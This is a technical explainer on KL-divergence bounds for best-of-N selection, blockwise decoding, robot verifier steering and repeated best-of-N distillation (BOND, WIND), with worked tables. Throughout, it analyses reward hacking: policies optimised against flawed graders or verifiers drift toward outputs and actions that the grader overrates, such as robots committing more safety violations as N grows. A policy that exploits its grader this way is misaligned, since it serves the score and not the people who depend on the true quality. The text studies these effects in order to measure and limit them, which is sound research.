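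The bound still holds when the grader is noisy. A language-model judge, for example, may give slightly different scores when it grades the same answer twice. Each candidate can then be treated as a pair, the answer and the random noise in its score. The N pairs are independent draws from one distribution, and the judge ranks them without any further randomness, so the bound applies to the pairs. Ignoring the noise afterwards merges pairs with the same answer, which cannot increase the divergence. The imaginary grader that drew a new random score at every call is the extreme case, where the divergence falls to zero.

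The bound also covers a judge that reads all N candidates together and picks one by any rule. If a set of outputs has probability s under the base policy, the selected output can belong to it only if at least one candidate does, so the probability of selecting from the set is at most 1 − (1−s)^N. Picking the top candidate in a strict ranking of continuous scores reaches this maximum for the top-scoring fraction s of outputs, whatever the value of s. Its divergence, K_N, is the largest that any way of choosing one of N independent draws can produce.

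### Continuous outputs and other measures of distance

Mroueh extended the bound beyond finite sets of outputs, so it can be used for models that generate images, for example. He also allowed the grader to give many outputs the same score, as a pass/fail test does, provided that selection doesn't change the relative probabilities of outputs with equal scores. Breaking ties at random meets this condition.

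His proof uses the data processing inequality, a general form of the argument about merging ranks. It states that applying the same operation to two random variables can't increase the divergence between their distributions. Because the inequality holds for many measures of distance, Mroueh could derive a bound for each of them:

| Measure | Bound for best-of-N | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
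| KL divergence | log N − (N−1)/N | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 |
| KL with the two policies swapped | N − 1 − log N | 1.61 | 12.2 | 58.8 |
| Total variation | (1/N)^(1/(N−1)) − (1/N)^(N/(N−1)) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Chi-squared | (N−1)²/(2N−1) | 1.29 | 7.26 | 31.3 |
| Hellinger | 2(√N − 1)²/(N+1) | 0.40 | 1.06 | 1.51 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | log[ N²/(2N−1) ] | 0.83 | 2.11 | 3.47 |

Total variation is the largest change in any event's probability, so with N = 16, selection can raise the share of outputs with a given flaw by at most 78 percentage points. The swapped KL divergence averages over the base policy's outputs instead of the selected ones. It grows almost in proportion to N because best-of-N nearly eliminates low-scoring outputs that the base policy produces.

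Mroueh used total variation to bound the difference between the gain in grader score and the gain in true reward. If the grader score and true reward never differ by more than a fixed amount on any output, the two gains differ by at most twice that amount times the total variation. For best-of-16 and a maximum error of 0.1, the gains differ by at most 0.16. This bound requires a limit on the grader's error over all possible outputs, which developers rarely have for a learned grader.

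### What this means for a KL budget

K_N is a conservative limit on drift. If a developer sets N so that K_N stays within the budget, the actual divergence does too, for every prompt, however many plausible answers the model has.

Answers can still be bad when the divergence is small. Suppose one of the two answers in the earlier model is right, the other is wrong, and the grader scores the wrong one higher. Best-of-16 then raises the share of wrong answers from 50% to 99.998%, with a divergence of only 0.69 nats. On a question like this, a budget of 1 nat would never prevent selection from replacing every right answer with a wrong one.

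The more common an error already is in the base policy's outputs, the less divergence it takes for selection to make it the only answer. If the grader scores a wrong answer highest and that answer appears in half of the outputs, 0.69 nats is enough. An error that appears once in ten outputs takes 2.3 nats, and one that appears once in a thousand takes 6.9. A low measured divergence on a short factual question could therefore mean that selection has changed little, or that it has turned a common mistake into the only answer.

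Replacing K_N with one of the tighter estimates would let a developer use more candidates within the same budget, but it would also reduce the safety margin. In the five-answer example with 100 candidates, the rare top-scoring answer is missing from 99% of runs, and each of those runs gives an estimate of about 1.4 nats. If a developer relied on those runs and moved to 10,000 candidates, the actual divergence would be 5.7 nats, and the rare answer would be selected about 63% of the time.

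## Choosing the best candidate at each step

The bound K_N applies to one selection among N complete outputs. A program can also select repeatedly while the model is still writing. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed one such method, *blockwise best-of-N*, in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. The program samples N continuations of a fixed length, for instance 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), and keeps the one with the highest grader score. It then does the same from the lengthened text, and repeats this until the continuation it keeps ends the answer.

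Choosing the best candidate at each step requires a grader that can score unfinished answers. Mudgal and colleagues trained a network they called a prefix scorer to predict the average reward an answer would get if the base policy wrote the rest of it. A user who asks for an essay can start reading once the first block is chosen, whereas ordinary best-of-N has to finish all N essays first.

Blockwise selection also needs far fewer candidates at each step than best-of-N on whole answers. In one experiment the reward was the length of the answer, so there was no gap between grader score and true reward. Blockwise selection with N = 6 produced answers about as long as best-of-50 on whole answers, at about the same KL divergence. A single selection adds at most 0.96 nats of KL divergence with six candidates and at most 2.93 with fifty, so the blockwise method must have made up the difference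 by selecting repeatedly, and three selections would be roughly enough.

### Adding up the divergence

In an appendix to their paper on the best-of-N bound, Beirami and colleagues proved a limit for blockwise selection. The proof rests on the chain rule for probabilities. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, each conditional on the text before it. This is true of the base policy and of the policy that blockwise selection produces. The logarithm turns the products into sums:

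log [ p_selected(y) / p_base(y) ] = Σ log [ p_selected(block i | earlier text) / p_base(block i | earlier text) ]

Averaging the left side over the selected answers gives the total KL divergence. On the right, each term becomes the divergence of one selection, given the text already chosen. The N candidates for that block are independent draws from the base policy continuing the same text, so the single-selection bound applies and the term is at most K_N, whatever the earlier blocks were. An answer that has ended adds no more terms. Therefore

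KL ≤ (expected number of blocks) × K_N

The proof makes no assumption about how the grader scores a partial answer. The expected number of blocks is for the selected answers, not the base policy's answers. If the grader favours longer answers, selection makes the answers longer and so increases the number of selections.

Suppose an answer has 20 blocks and the program picks the best of four candidates for each block. It generates 80 blocks, as much text as four full answers. The limit is 20 × 0.636, or 12.7 nats. Selecting once among full answers would require about 900,000 of them to match that limit. Best-of-80 on full answers generates twenty times as much text as the blockwise program but reaches at most 3.4 nats.

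| Procedure | Text generated, in full answers | Limit in nats | Single selection with the same limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best of 4 whole answers | 4 | 0.64 | best of 4 |
| Best of 80 whole answers | 80 | 3.39 | best of 80 |
| Best of 4 at each of 5 blocks | 4 | 3.18 | best of 64 |
| Best of 2 at each of 20 blocks | 2 | 3.86 | best of 128 |
| Best of 4 at each of 20 blocks | 4 | 12.73 | best of 914,000 |

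N alone therefore doesn't determine the optimisation pressure. A developer also has to count the selections.

The cap on how much likelier a flaw can become weakens in the same way. One selection can make an output at most N times likelier. Over m blocks, the limit rises to N^m, which is about a trillion for 20 selections among four candidates. Suppose a flaw requires two unusual steps in different blocks, each with a probability of one in 100. The base policy produces the flaw once in 10,000 answers, and best-of-4 on whole answers can raise that to at most four in 10,000. If the grader scores both steps above the alternatives, blockwise best-of-4 selects each step 3.9% of the time and produces the flaw in 15.5 answers out of 10,000.

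The actual divergence can be well below the limit, because the candidates sampled for a short block are often identical. If every block had only two possible continuations, both equally likely, best-of-4 would add 0.46 nats per block, for a total of 9.2 nats instead of 12.7. Selection adds no divergence at a block where the base policy has only one possible continuation.

### Blockwise selection in practice

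Mudgal and colleagues used the same limit to plot blockwise selection on their graphs of reward against KL divergence. They considered only values below 10 nats, citing earlier evidence that policies overfit the grader beyond that point. In a test of helpfulness and harmlessness judged by a larger language model, blockwise selection improved the answers substantially but didn't match best-of-N on whole answers at equal divergence. This may be because the prefix scorers were less accurate than the ordinary reward model. On held-out human comparisons of complete answers, they agreed with people about 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model.

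Smaller blocks generally gave a lower win rate for the same divergence in nats. Part of this may be due to the formula the researchers used to calculate the divergence. Candidates repeat more often when blocks are short, so the formula probably overstates the divergence most for the smallest blocks, which makes their results look worse on the graph.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) compares blockwise selection with best-of-N on whole answers, using 1,024 prompts and 256-token answers. The comparison used the worst of several grader scores. Picking the best of four candidates every 16 tokens was enough to beat best-of-16 on whole answers. The blockwise method generated a quarter as much text, but with 16 selections its upper limit on KL divergence is 10.2 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. Because the comparison used grader scores, it doesn't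 settle which answers people would have preferred.

### Robots that select many times per task

Robotics also uses stepwise selection. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. *RL²-VLA* (2026) describes learned verifiers, such as RoboMonkey and CoVer, that score several of the model's candidate actions at each time step so that the robot can carry out the best one.

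Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested this kind of selection with a verifier that makes mistakes. They used a physics simulator as the verifier, rather than a learned network, so that they could control its errors exactly. The base policy was π0.5, an existing robot model, and each candidate was a short sequence of actions. The verifier predicted the next five control steps for each candidate and scored them on safety and task progress, weighted equally. The simulated robot then executed the winning sequence for five steps before the next selection.

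The researchers gave the verifier one of three faults. The first added random noise to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 cm along each axis. The second made the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, and the third made it respond too strongly. The 60 test cases covered tasks such as grasping objects correctly and avoiding obstacles or simulated human hands. Each case had ten attempts, and N ranged from 1 to 75.

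Each attempt lasted at most 200 control steps, so the robot could make up to 40 selections. The paper lists 20,035 decisions for the noisy verifier at N = 75. If these come from all 600 attempts, the average is about 33 per attempt. The chain rule still applies here because the physical response to a given action is the same under both policies and cancels out of the ratio. Each selection among 75 candidates adds at most 3.33 nats of KL divergence, so 40 selections add at most 133. Selecting once among complete attempts would require about 10^58 attempts to reach 133 nats.

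A budget of 10 nats would be very restrictive here, because over 40 selections it would allow two candidates per step (7.7 nats in total) but not three (17.3 nats).

The table shows the share of attempts that completed the task without breaking a safety constraint and the share with at least one violation. For soft best-of-N, the randomised form of selection, it shows the best setting the researchers highlighted for each fault.

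| Verifier | N | Safe completion | Violations | Safe completion and violations with soft best-of-N |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% | – |
| Accurate simulator | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% | – |
| Noisy object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% | 45.8% and 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% | 53.0% and 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% | 52.2% and 7.2% |

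With a faulty verifier, 75 candidates were still slightly better than one on average. The faults removed about half of the gain in safe completion and most of the reduction in violations. With the accurate simulator, five candidates brought safe completion to about 50%, and adding 70 more hardly raised it.

Some tasks had clearly worse results at larger N, which the averages don't show. On the hardest tasks involving human safety, with a verifier in which the arm responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, while violations rose from 10% to 18%. The pattern remained when the researchers increased the number of attempts per case from ten to 18. In a task that involved handing over a soda can, with noise in the object positions, completion fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75, without any violations. In a banana-placement task, the robot always finished,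 but violations rose from 40% at N = 5 to 80% at N = 50.

Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and the soda and banana figures come from only ten attempts per value of N. The human-safety example also isn't typical of overoptimisation, since the verifier's own average score fell between N = 30 and N = 75. The frypan-placement task is closer to the usual pattern, because with noisy positions the average predicted score rose from 0.119 at N = 5 to 0.196 at N = 75, while the score of the same actions in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task with the noisy verifier but always did with the accurate one.

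### Why softer selection helped only a little

Some unsafe choices happen because the progress score outweighs a violation the verifier predicted, and others because the verifier rated an unsafe action as safe. To count the second kind, Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions from 400 attempts with the noisy verifier, discarded every candidate with a predicted violation, and picked the remaining candidate with the best progress score. The number of unsafe picks rose from 95 when they used the first five candidates to 161 when they used all 75.

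The states were the same for every N, so this rise comes from selection and not from the robot getting into harder situations. But the counts aren't perfectly comparable, because with five candidates the researchers left out 268 decisions that had no option that looked safe. With 75 candidates, every decision had at least one that looked safe, so some of the extra unsafe picks may come from those 268 decisions.

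Soft selection reduces the influence of a single overrated candidate, but it uses the same faulty scores. If it is too sharp, it still favours overrated candidates. Making it gentler reduces this effect but also discards useful information in the scores, and the gentlest setting in the study lost most of the benefit of selection. When the object positions were noisy, there was little benefit to recover, because the noise made scores for candidates at the same decision vary more than four times as much as under the other two faults. Most of this extra variation was unrelated to the candidates' quality.

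The best settings also differed between faults, so a developer who doesn't know the verifier's fault can't choose the best one in advance. Even the larger gains of about four percentage points are uncertain, because with 600 attempts per setting, the standard error of the difference between two rates is almost three points. Picking the best of several settings on the same cases also makes the gain look larger than it is.

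Refitting the weights on safety and progress was no more reliable. It raised safe completion on the hardest human-safety tasks to 86% at N = 75, but made both measures worse in cases where the verifier's arm responded too weakly. The fitted weight on safety was zero for the noisy verifier.

### Choices that lead to unfamiliar states

The chain-rule limit adds up how far each selection moves the policy. It doesn't account for the grader's accuracy at later steps, where the states depend partly on earlier selections.

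Suppose a robot makes 40 selections, and the grader picks a harmful action 1% of the time in familiar states. If that rate stays constant, the expected number of harmful actions is 0.4. If instead the first harmful action takes the robot into unfamiliar states, where the grader picks a harmful action 30% of the time, the expected number rises to 2.4. The KL limit is the same in both cases because N and the number of selections are the same.

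A small total divergence would at least limit how often the robot reaches states that are rare under the base policy. A limit of 133 nats is far too large for this, because by itself it wouldn't rule out a robot that always ended up in a state the base policy reaches once in 10^57 attempts.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect with graders learned from preference comparisons. Their planner starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations. At every control step, it scores 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan and executes the first action of a weighted average of them. In the limit of hard search, all the weight goes to the top-scoring plan, which is best-of-N over plans. In nearly every setting where hard search exploited the grader, the grader ranked plans less accurately in the states the search reached than in those the original policy visited.

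For a planner that follows its top-scoring plan, in a world without random events, the change in true return over an episode splits into a sum over steps:

change in return = Σ ( selection gain − cost of noise + horizon gap )

The selection gain is how much better the chosen plan is than the average candidate. The loss from noise arises because the candidates are noisy versions of an already good plan. The horizon gap is the difference between an action's effect within the planner's 20-step window and its effect over the rest of the episode.

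In a task where a robot arm had to open a drawer, the original policy had a return of 898. With hard search and a grader trained on 500 comparisons, the selection gains added up to −151, so the grader's choices were worse than the average candidate. A perfect grader's gains added up to +632. In a plate-sliding task, the selection gains were positive and the loss came from the horizon gap, which can cause a loss even with a perfect grader. In a hopping task, hard search on the true reward reduced the return from 575 to 396, because the search chose movements that scored well for 20 steps but the robot fell over later.

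Bakshi and Bose also tested ordinary best-of-N on single actions. On the drawer task, one noisy action at each step gave a return of 755. Selecting the best of 16 with a verifier trained on 500 comparisons reduced the return to 530. With 2,000 comparisons, selection beat the single noisy action at every N they tried.

Testing the grader on held-out comparisons didn't reveal the problem. The drawer planner's grader, trained on 500 comparisons, ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true return. Taking half of the 500 comparisons from the planner's own episodes raised hard search's return from 504 to 834, although the arm still failed to open the drawer in two of ten runs.

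## Retraining on the winners and selecting again

Blockwise selection leaves the model unchanged. In *best-of-N distillation*, a developer trains the model on its own winning answers, so that one sample from the new model ranks about as high as the best of N samples from the old one. Users no longer have to wait for N candidates, and the developer can repeat the process with the retrained model as the new base policy.

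Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind developed a method of this kind in *BOND*. They preferred several rounds with a small N to one round with a large N, partly because drawing many candidates for every training prompt takes a lot of compute. After a few rounds, however, the cumulative selection is far stronger than the small N suggests.

### How the rounds multiply

If training reproduces the best-of-N distribution exactly and the same grader ranks the outputs in every round, taking the best of N samples from the first retrained model is equivalent to taking the best of N² from the original model. A sample from the retrained model is below rank t, on the original model's scale from 0 to 1, with probability t^N. The best of N such samples is below t only if all N are, which has probability (t^N)^N = t^(N²), the same as for the best of N² samples from the original model.

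Each further round raises the probability to the Nth power again. After k rounds, the model's outputs have the same distribution as a single selection among N^k candidates. Putting N^k into the formula for the best-of-N bound gives

KL from the original model = k log N − 1 + N^(−k)

As before, this is an upper bound when some outputs are common enough to repeat.

After the first few rounds, each new round adds almost log N nats and needs only N more candidates per training prompt. Eight rounds of best-of-4 reach 10.1 nats with 32 candidates per prompt, while a single selection would need 65,536. Repeated distillation therefore removes the sampling constraint that had limited best-of-N to small amounts of optimisation.

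### Three ways to repeat best-of-4 five times

A program could draw five batches of four answers from the original model, pick the best of each batch, and then pick the best of the five winners. This is best-of-20, because the overall winner is the highest-scoring of all 20 answers. The program could instead divide one answer into five blocks and pick the best of four candidates for each block. Or a developer could retrain the model five times on its best-of-4 outputs.

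| Procedure | KL from the original model, in nats | Most that a flaw's frequency can multiply |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pool five winners and pick the best | 2.05 | 20 |
| Pick the best of 4 at each of 5 blocks | at most 3.18 | 1,024 |
| Retrain five times on best-of-4 outputs | 5.93 | 1,024 |

Retraining moves the furthest of the three methods because each round selects whole answers from a model that earlier rounds have already shifted towards high scores. Pooling draws every candidate from the original model, and with blocks, each selection affects a different part of the answer.

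### Why the latest checkpoint is the wrong reference

Each retrained model is the best-of-4 version of the one before it, so the divergence between consecutive models is always 0.64 nats. The last column below tracks a flaw that appears in one in 10,000 of the original model's outputs and that the grader scores above everything else.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single selection | Sum of the per-round divergences | KL from the original model | Outputs with the flaw |
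|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | best of 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.04% |
| 2 | best of 16 | 1.27 | 1.84 | 0.16% |
| 3 | best of 64 | 1.91 | 3.17 | 0.64% |
| 4 | best of 256 | 2.55 | 4.55 | 2.5% |
| 5 | best of 1,024 | 3.18 | 5.93 | 9.7% |

Two more rounds would raise the flaw's share to 81%.

The per-round divergences don't add up to the total because each one averages over a different model's outputs. The log ratio between the final and original models splits into five terms, one per round, much as it split into blocks in the blockwise proof. But the total divergence averages all five terms over the final model's outputs, most of which every earlier round strongly favoured. On those outputs, the first round contributes 1.38 nats instead of 0.64, and only the last round still contributes 0.64. Blockwise selection doesn't have this problem because each block's term is already an average over the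 finished answers.

With a budget of 4 nats, the model would exceed the limit in the fourth round, but a developer who added up the per-round figures would think that 0.8 nats remained after the fifth. Comparing each model only with the previous checkpoint is worse, since the result stays at 0.64 nats however far the model has drifted.

Adding up the per-round divergences understates the total drift even more when the steps are smaller. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are also equivalent to one round of best-of-1,024, but their per-round divergences add up to only 1.93 nats. Keeping the original model and measuring the current model's divergence from it directly avoids this problem.

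Reinforcement learning can have the same problem. Gao and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that implicitly penalises moving away from a recent version of the policy. They noted that this greatly slows divergence from the initial policy, but it doesn't limit the total divergence.

### BOND's training target and results

BOND trains the model with two losses. The first rewards imitating the winning answers, so the model learns to cover everything best-of-N would return. The second penalises answers that best-of-N would rarely return. Sessa and colleagues found that an equal mix of the two came closer to the best-of-N distribution overall than either did alone.

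They also showed that best-of-N is the exact solution to a reinforcement-learning problem with a KL penalty. With continuous scores, the reward is log u, where u is an output's rank under the base policy, and the penalty coefficient is 1/(N−1). For best-of-4, the coefficient is 1/3. Five rounds of best-of-4 correspond to a single selection among 1,024 candidates, so the coefficient relative to the original model falls to 1/1,023 without the developer changing any setting.

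Since log u falls steeply towards the lowest ranks, this reward mainly discourages bad outputs. Sessa and colleagues conjectured that the method would be harder for a model to exploit for this reason and because it uses only ranks. The method gives no protection against an error that puts a bad output at the top of the ranking.

The researchers first tested repeated distillation on XSum, a summarisation benchmark, with a grader trained to judge whether the source text supports the summary. They replaced the base policy every 1,000 training steps and used N = 2 or N = 4. For comparison, they distilled best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 from a fixed base. The fixed-base runs levelled off, soonest for the smallest N, while the repeated runs kept improving. Both kinds of run showed essentially the same trade-off between average log rank and KL divergence from the original model, as expected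 from the N^k result.

For its Gemma models, Google used J-BOND, a version of BOND that takes less compute, with N = 2. At each training step, J-BOND moves the base policy slightly towards the current model instead of replacing the base at intervals. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, this gave the same grader score as replacing the base every 50 steps, with a much lower KL divergence from the original model. J-BOND also achieved a higher grader score at a given KL divergence than ordinary reinforcement learning did at any of four penalty strengths. Google used it to fine-tune several released models, including Gemma 1.1.

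These curves all show the grader's score or rank, with no gold model or human ratings for comparison. They show that repeated distillation raises a grader's score efficiently, but a model could produce equally good curves while its true reward was falling.

### Where the rounds end

*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proves that if exact rounds continue indefinitely with the same grader, the model ends up producing only the top-scoring answers to each prompt. Answers that tie for the top score keep their original relative probabilities.

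As with a single selection at very large N, the final divergence is log(1/p), where p is the original probability of the top-scoring answers. If the only top-scoring answer exploits a grader error and has an original probability of one in a million, the final divergence is 13.8 nats. Exact best-of-4 retraining would produce that answer 65% of the time after ten rounds and almost always after twelve.

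Yang and colleagues also analysed a version that pulls the model back towards the original in every round by taking a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities. They proved that this version converges to an equilibrium of a game between two policies. The game rewards each policy for scoring at least as high as the other and penalises it for its KL divergence from the original model.

The pull has to be surprisingly strong to stop the drift. Suppose that a model is currently equivalent to best-of-m from the original, and that each round gives a weight of w to the newly selected distribution and 1−w to the original. With continuous ranks, the next model is equivalent to best-of-m′, where

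m′ = N w m + 1 − w

For N = 4, m keeps growing unless w is below one quarter. If the original has a weight of 80% (w = 0.2), m settles at 4, the same drift as one round of best-of-4. If the original has a weight of 70% (w = 0.3), m still grows by more than a fifth in every round.

If the base policy follows the current model, as in J-BOND, there is no fixed pull towards the original model. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a study of image-generating models, gives a similar analysis of repeated training against a reward. It concludes that a moving-average reference slows the build-up of optimisation, but that without a term tied to the initial model, the policy can still become concentrated on high-scoring outputs and more prone to exploiting the grader.

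Yang and colleagues proposed WIND as a faster alternative that keeps a penalty for moving away from the original model. Their bound on its final error includes a term 2δ/β, where δ is the judge's largest error in its preference between two answers and β is the strength of the penalty. More rounds don't reduce this term. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the term allows the trained model to end up one nat away from the intended one.

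WIND and a variant of J-BOND were compared over three rounds, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and using 20,000 prompts per round. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored by GPT-4, the J-BOND variant fell from 7.86 after the first round to 7.78 after the third, while WIND rose from 7.99 to 8.20. The J-BOND variant's decline would fit overoptimisation, but it is small and could have other causes.

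### When training is imperfect

A trained network will only approximate the best-of-N distribution, and small shortfalls compound over successive rounds. If each round of best-of-4 achieves only what best-of-3 would, five rounds are equivalent to best-of-243 instead of best-of-1,024, and the divergence is 4.50 nats instead of 5.93.

Errors in estimating ranks have the opposite effect on some outputs. BOND estimates a rank by comparing an output with a few samples from the base policy, so an output at the 99th percentile can easily appear to be the best possible. Because the formula raises the rank to the power N−1, this mistake makes the output's target probability about 3% too high with N = 4, but too high by a factor of about 29,000 with N = 1,024. This is another reason that Sessa and colleagues preferred small steps.

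Training can also reduce drift. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026), which uses a different distillation method, reports that a student model scored 71.1 on average, compared with 73.8 for its teacher, with a quarter of the teacher's KL divergence from the base model. Some of the teacher's divergence evidently contributed little to its score.

The formula therefore gives only a rough estimate of how far a distilled model has moved. The limit on flaws is also no longer guaranteed, because a retrained network generalises from its examples and may make some outputs much more than N times likelier. The developer has to measure the divergence and the flaw rate on the trained model.

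### Replacing the grader between rounds

A fixed grader rewards the same mistakes in every round. Developers can instead collect new human comparisons on the current model's outputs and train a new grader before the next round.

With exact retraining, changing graders between rounds can't raise the divergence above the value given by the N^k formula. One round can raise the probability of a set of outputs from s to at most 1 − (1−s)^N, whatever the grader. Applying this limit k times gives 1 − (1−s)^(N^k), which is also the limit for one selection among N^k candidates. If five graders ranked outputs independently of one another, five rounds of best-of-4 would produce exactly 3.18 nats. In practice, successive graders agree on many outputs, so the formula's value of 5.93 nats is the safer figure for a budget.

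Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve for reinforcement learning to predict how much new graders would help. They assumed that the coefficients a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances d, the square roots of the KL divergences, add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each one gains (d/k)(a − b log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d (a − b log d + b log k)

Refreshing the grader over k rounds adds b d log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 b d, and going from two to four adds the same amount again. The researchers expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

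The gain depends on b, which Gao and colleagues linked mostly to outputs unlike the grader's training data. A new grader is trained on the current model's outputs, so they are no longer unlike its training data. Its scores are still noisy, though, and the resulting loss, which affects a, stays the same. The prediction applies to reinforcement learning and doesn't carry over directly to best-of-N distillation, where distances don't add across rounds. Adding the distances for five exact rounds of best-of-4 with the same grader would give 15.9 nats instead of 5.93.

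In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a policy over four rounds of reinforcement learning, with a new grader each round. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the graders had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. In every round, the gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions, and they trained the new grader on these comparisons. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

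New graders clearly helped: beyond about 200 nats, the gold score of the first-round policy fell below zero, while fourth-round policies still scored above zero when each round had restarted from the original model. Training each grader on all the comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. The gap between grader and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. In every round, the distributions of the two scores also moved apart again at high divergence, though their averages partly hid this.

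The starting point of each round also mattered. Policies that restarted from the original model improved in every round. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the divergence accumulated, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of earlier policies gave steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover.

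These results are consistent with Gao and colleagues' claim that new graders reduce overoptimisation with diminishing returns, but they don't test the formula itself. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last, whereas the most successful policies restarted each time. The policies that continued had trained for 6,000 steps per round with a very weak KL penalty, so many had passed their peak before the next grader was introduced. Shorter rounds might have worked better, and Wolf and colleagues stressed the importance of stopping early.

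For best-of-N distillation, restarting would mean training the new grader on all the comparisons so far and then distilling from the original model again. With exact best-of-4, the model would end up 0.64 nats from the original no matter how many times the developer had replaced the grader. Further improvement would have to come from a better grader or a larger N.

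## Graders whose errors have thin or heavy tails

A developer can use a KL budget to limit harm if they also know how quickly large errors become rare among the base policy's outputs. If large errors become rare fast enough, the budget limits how far the average error can move. Otherwise, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high grader score with almost no divergence from the base policy.

A quantity has *thin tails* if its extreme values are about as rare as under a bell curve, or rarer. Let X be any number attached to an output, such as its true reward or the grader's error on it, and let E_base be the average over the base policy's outputs. X is *sub-Gaussian with scale s* if, for every number λ,

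E_base[ exp(λ(X − mean)) ] ≤ exp(λ²s²/2)

For a bell curve, s is the standard deviation. For a quantity confined to an interval, s is at most half the interval's width.

If X meets this condition, a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the base policy can change the mean of X by at most

s × √(2K)

in either direction. The limit applies to any way of changing the policy, including best-of-N and reinforcement learning.

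### Proving the square-root bound

The proof starts from the *entropy inequality*, which holds for any function h of the outputs. Let E_sel be the average over the outputs after selection, and r the density ratio. Converting from one average to the other gives

E_base[ exp(h) ] ≥ E_sel[ exp(h)/r ]

The two sides are equal unless there are outputs that selection never returns. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

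log E_base[ exp(h) ] ≥ E_sel[h] − E_sel[log r] = E_sel[h] − K

Rearranging gives the entropy inequality:

E_sel[h] ≤ K + log E_base[ exp(h) ]

Now let h be λ(X − mean), with λ positive. The left side becomes λ times the shift in the mean, and the thin-tail condition limits the last term to λ²s²/2. Dividing by λ gives

shift ≤ K/λ + λs²/2

This holds for every positive λ, and the right side is smallest at λ = √(2K)/s. Both terms then equal s√(K/2), so they sum to s√(2K). Applying the same argument to −X bounds how far the mean can fall.

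No limit smaller than s√(2K) would work for every thin-tailed quantity, because a bell curve can reach it. Shifting a bell curve with standard deviation s by a distance m produces a divergence of K = m²/(2s²), so m = s√(2K).

Statisticians used this argument before it was applied to language models. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, studied an analyst who looks at many results and reports the most striking one. In their example, a scientist measures how strongly each of 2,000 genes correlates with weight loss and reports the highest correlation, which would usually be lower if the study were repeated. They proved that the average overestimate is at most s√(2I), where s is the scale of the noise and I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the estimates, which measures how much the choice depends on the estimates. Picking one of 2,000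 genes involves at most log 2,000 nats of information, so the average overestimate is at most 3.9 times the scale of the noise.

Mroueh applied the bound to language model alignment, substituting K_N for best-of-N. For 16 candidates, this lowers the limit from 2.35s, given by the older formula √(2 log N), to 1.92s. The bound also helps explain why Gao and colleagues saw such regular curves when they plotted scores against the square root of the KL divergence. If the base policy's scores have thin tails, no training algorithm can raise the average score faster than this square root grows.

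Mroueh also derived an upper bound on the true reward for reinforcement learning. The bound is the same square root minus a term proportional to a KL divergence, much like Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve. But Mroueh had to assume that the grader's overestimate grows at least in proportion to the divergence, so the result doesn't explain why overestimation happens.

### Limits on the overestimate and on the fall in quality

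The grader score is the true reward plus the grader's error. The bound limits how much selection can inflate the winner's score when applied to the error, and how far quality can fall when applied to the true reward. The second limit doesn't depend on the grader, so it holds even for a grader designed to pick bad answers.

A developer who knows the scale of the error, s, can sometimes use the limits to prove that selection helped. If selection raises the average grader score by G, the average true reward must have risen by at least G − s√(2K), so selection helped if this bound is positive.

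Both scales have to be measured among answers to the same prompt, because best-of-N never chooses between prompts. The scale of the error is harder to find, since it requires the true reward of many outputs. A later section covers a bound that depends on both the amount of preference data and KL divergence.

The limit is weak protection against harm. If quality follows a bell curve, the limit for best-of-16 allows the true reward to fall by 1.92 standard deviations, which would bring the average answer down to about the base policy's 3rd percentile. Even best-of-2 could lower it by 0.62 standard deviations. If quality is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, s can be as large as 0.5, and the limit for best-of-16 is then 0.96, almost the whole scale. The total variation bound of 0.78 from the earlier table is tighter in that case.

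### An example with 16 candidates

Suppose the true reward and the grader's error are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The grader's score then has variance 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41.

The largest of 16 draws from a standard bell curve averages 1.77, so the winner's grader score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or 2.50. As in Gao and colleagues' account of random grader noise, a high score is on average half true reward and half error, so each rises by 1.25. The square-root bound on each increase is 1.92.

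| N | Limit on each shift, √(2K_N) | Winner's average true reward | Winner's average error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 2.52 | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 3.44 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

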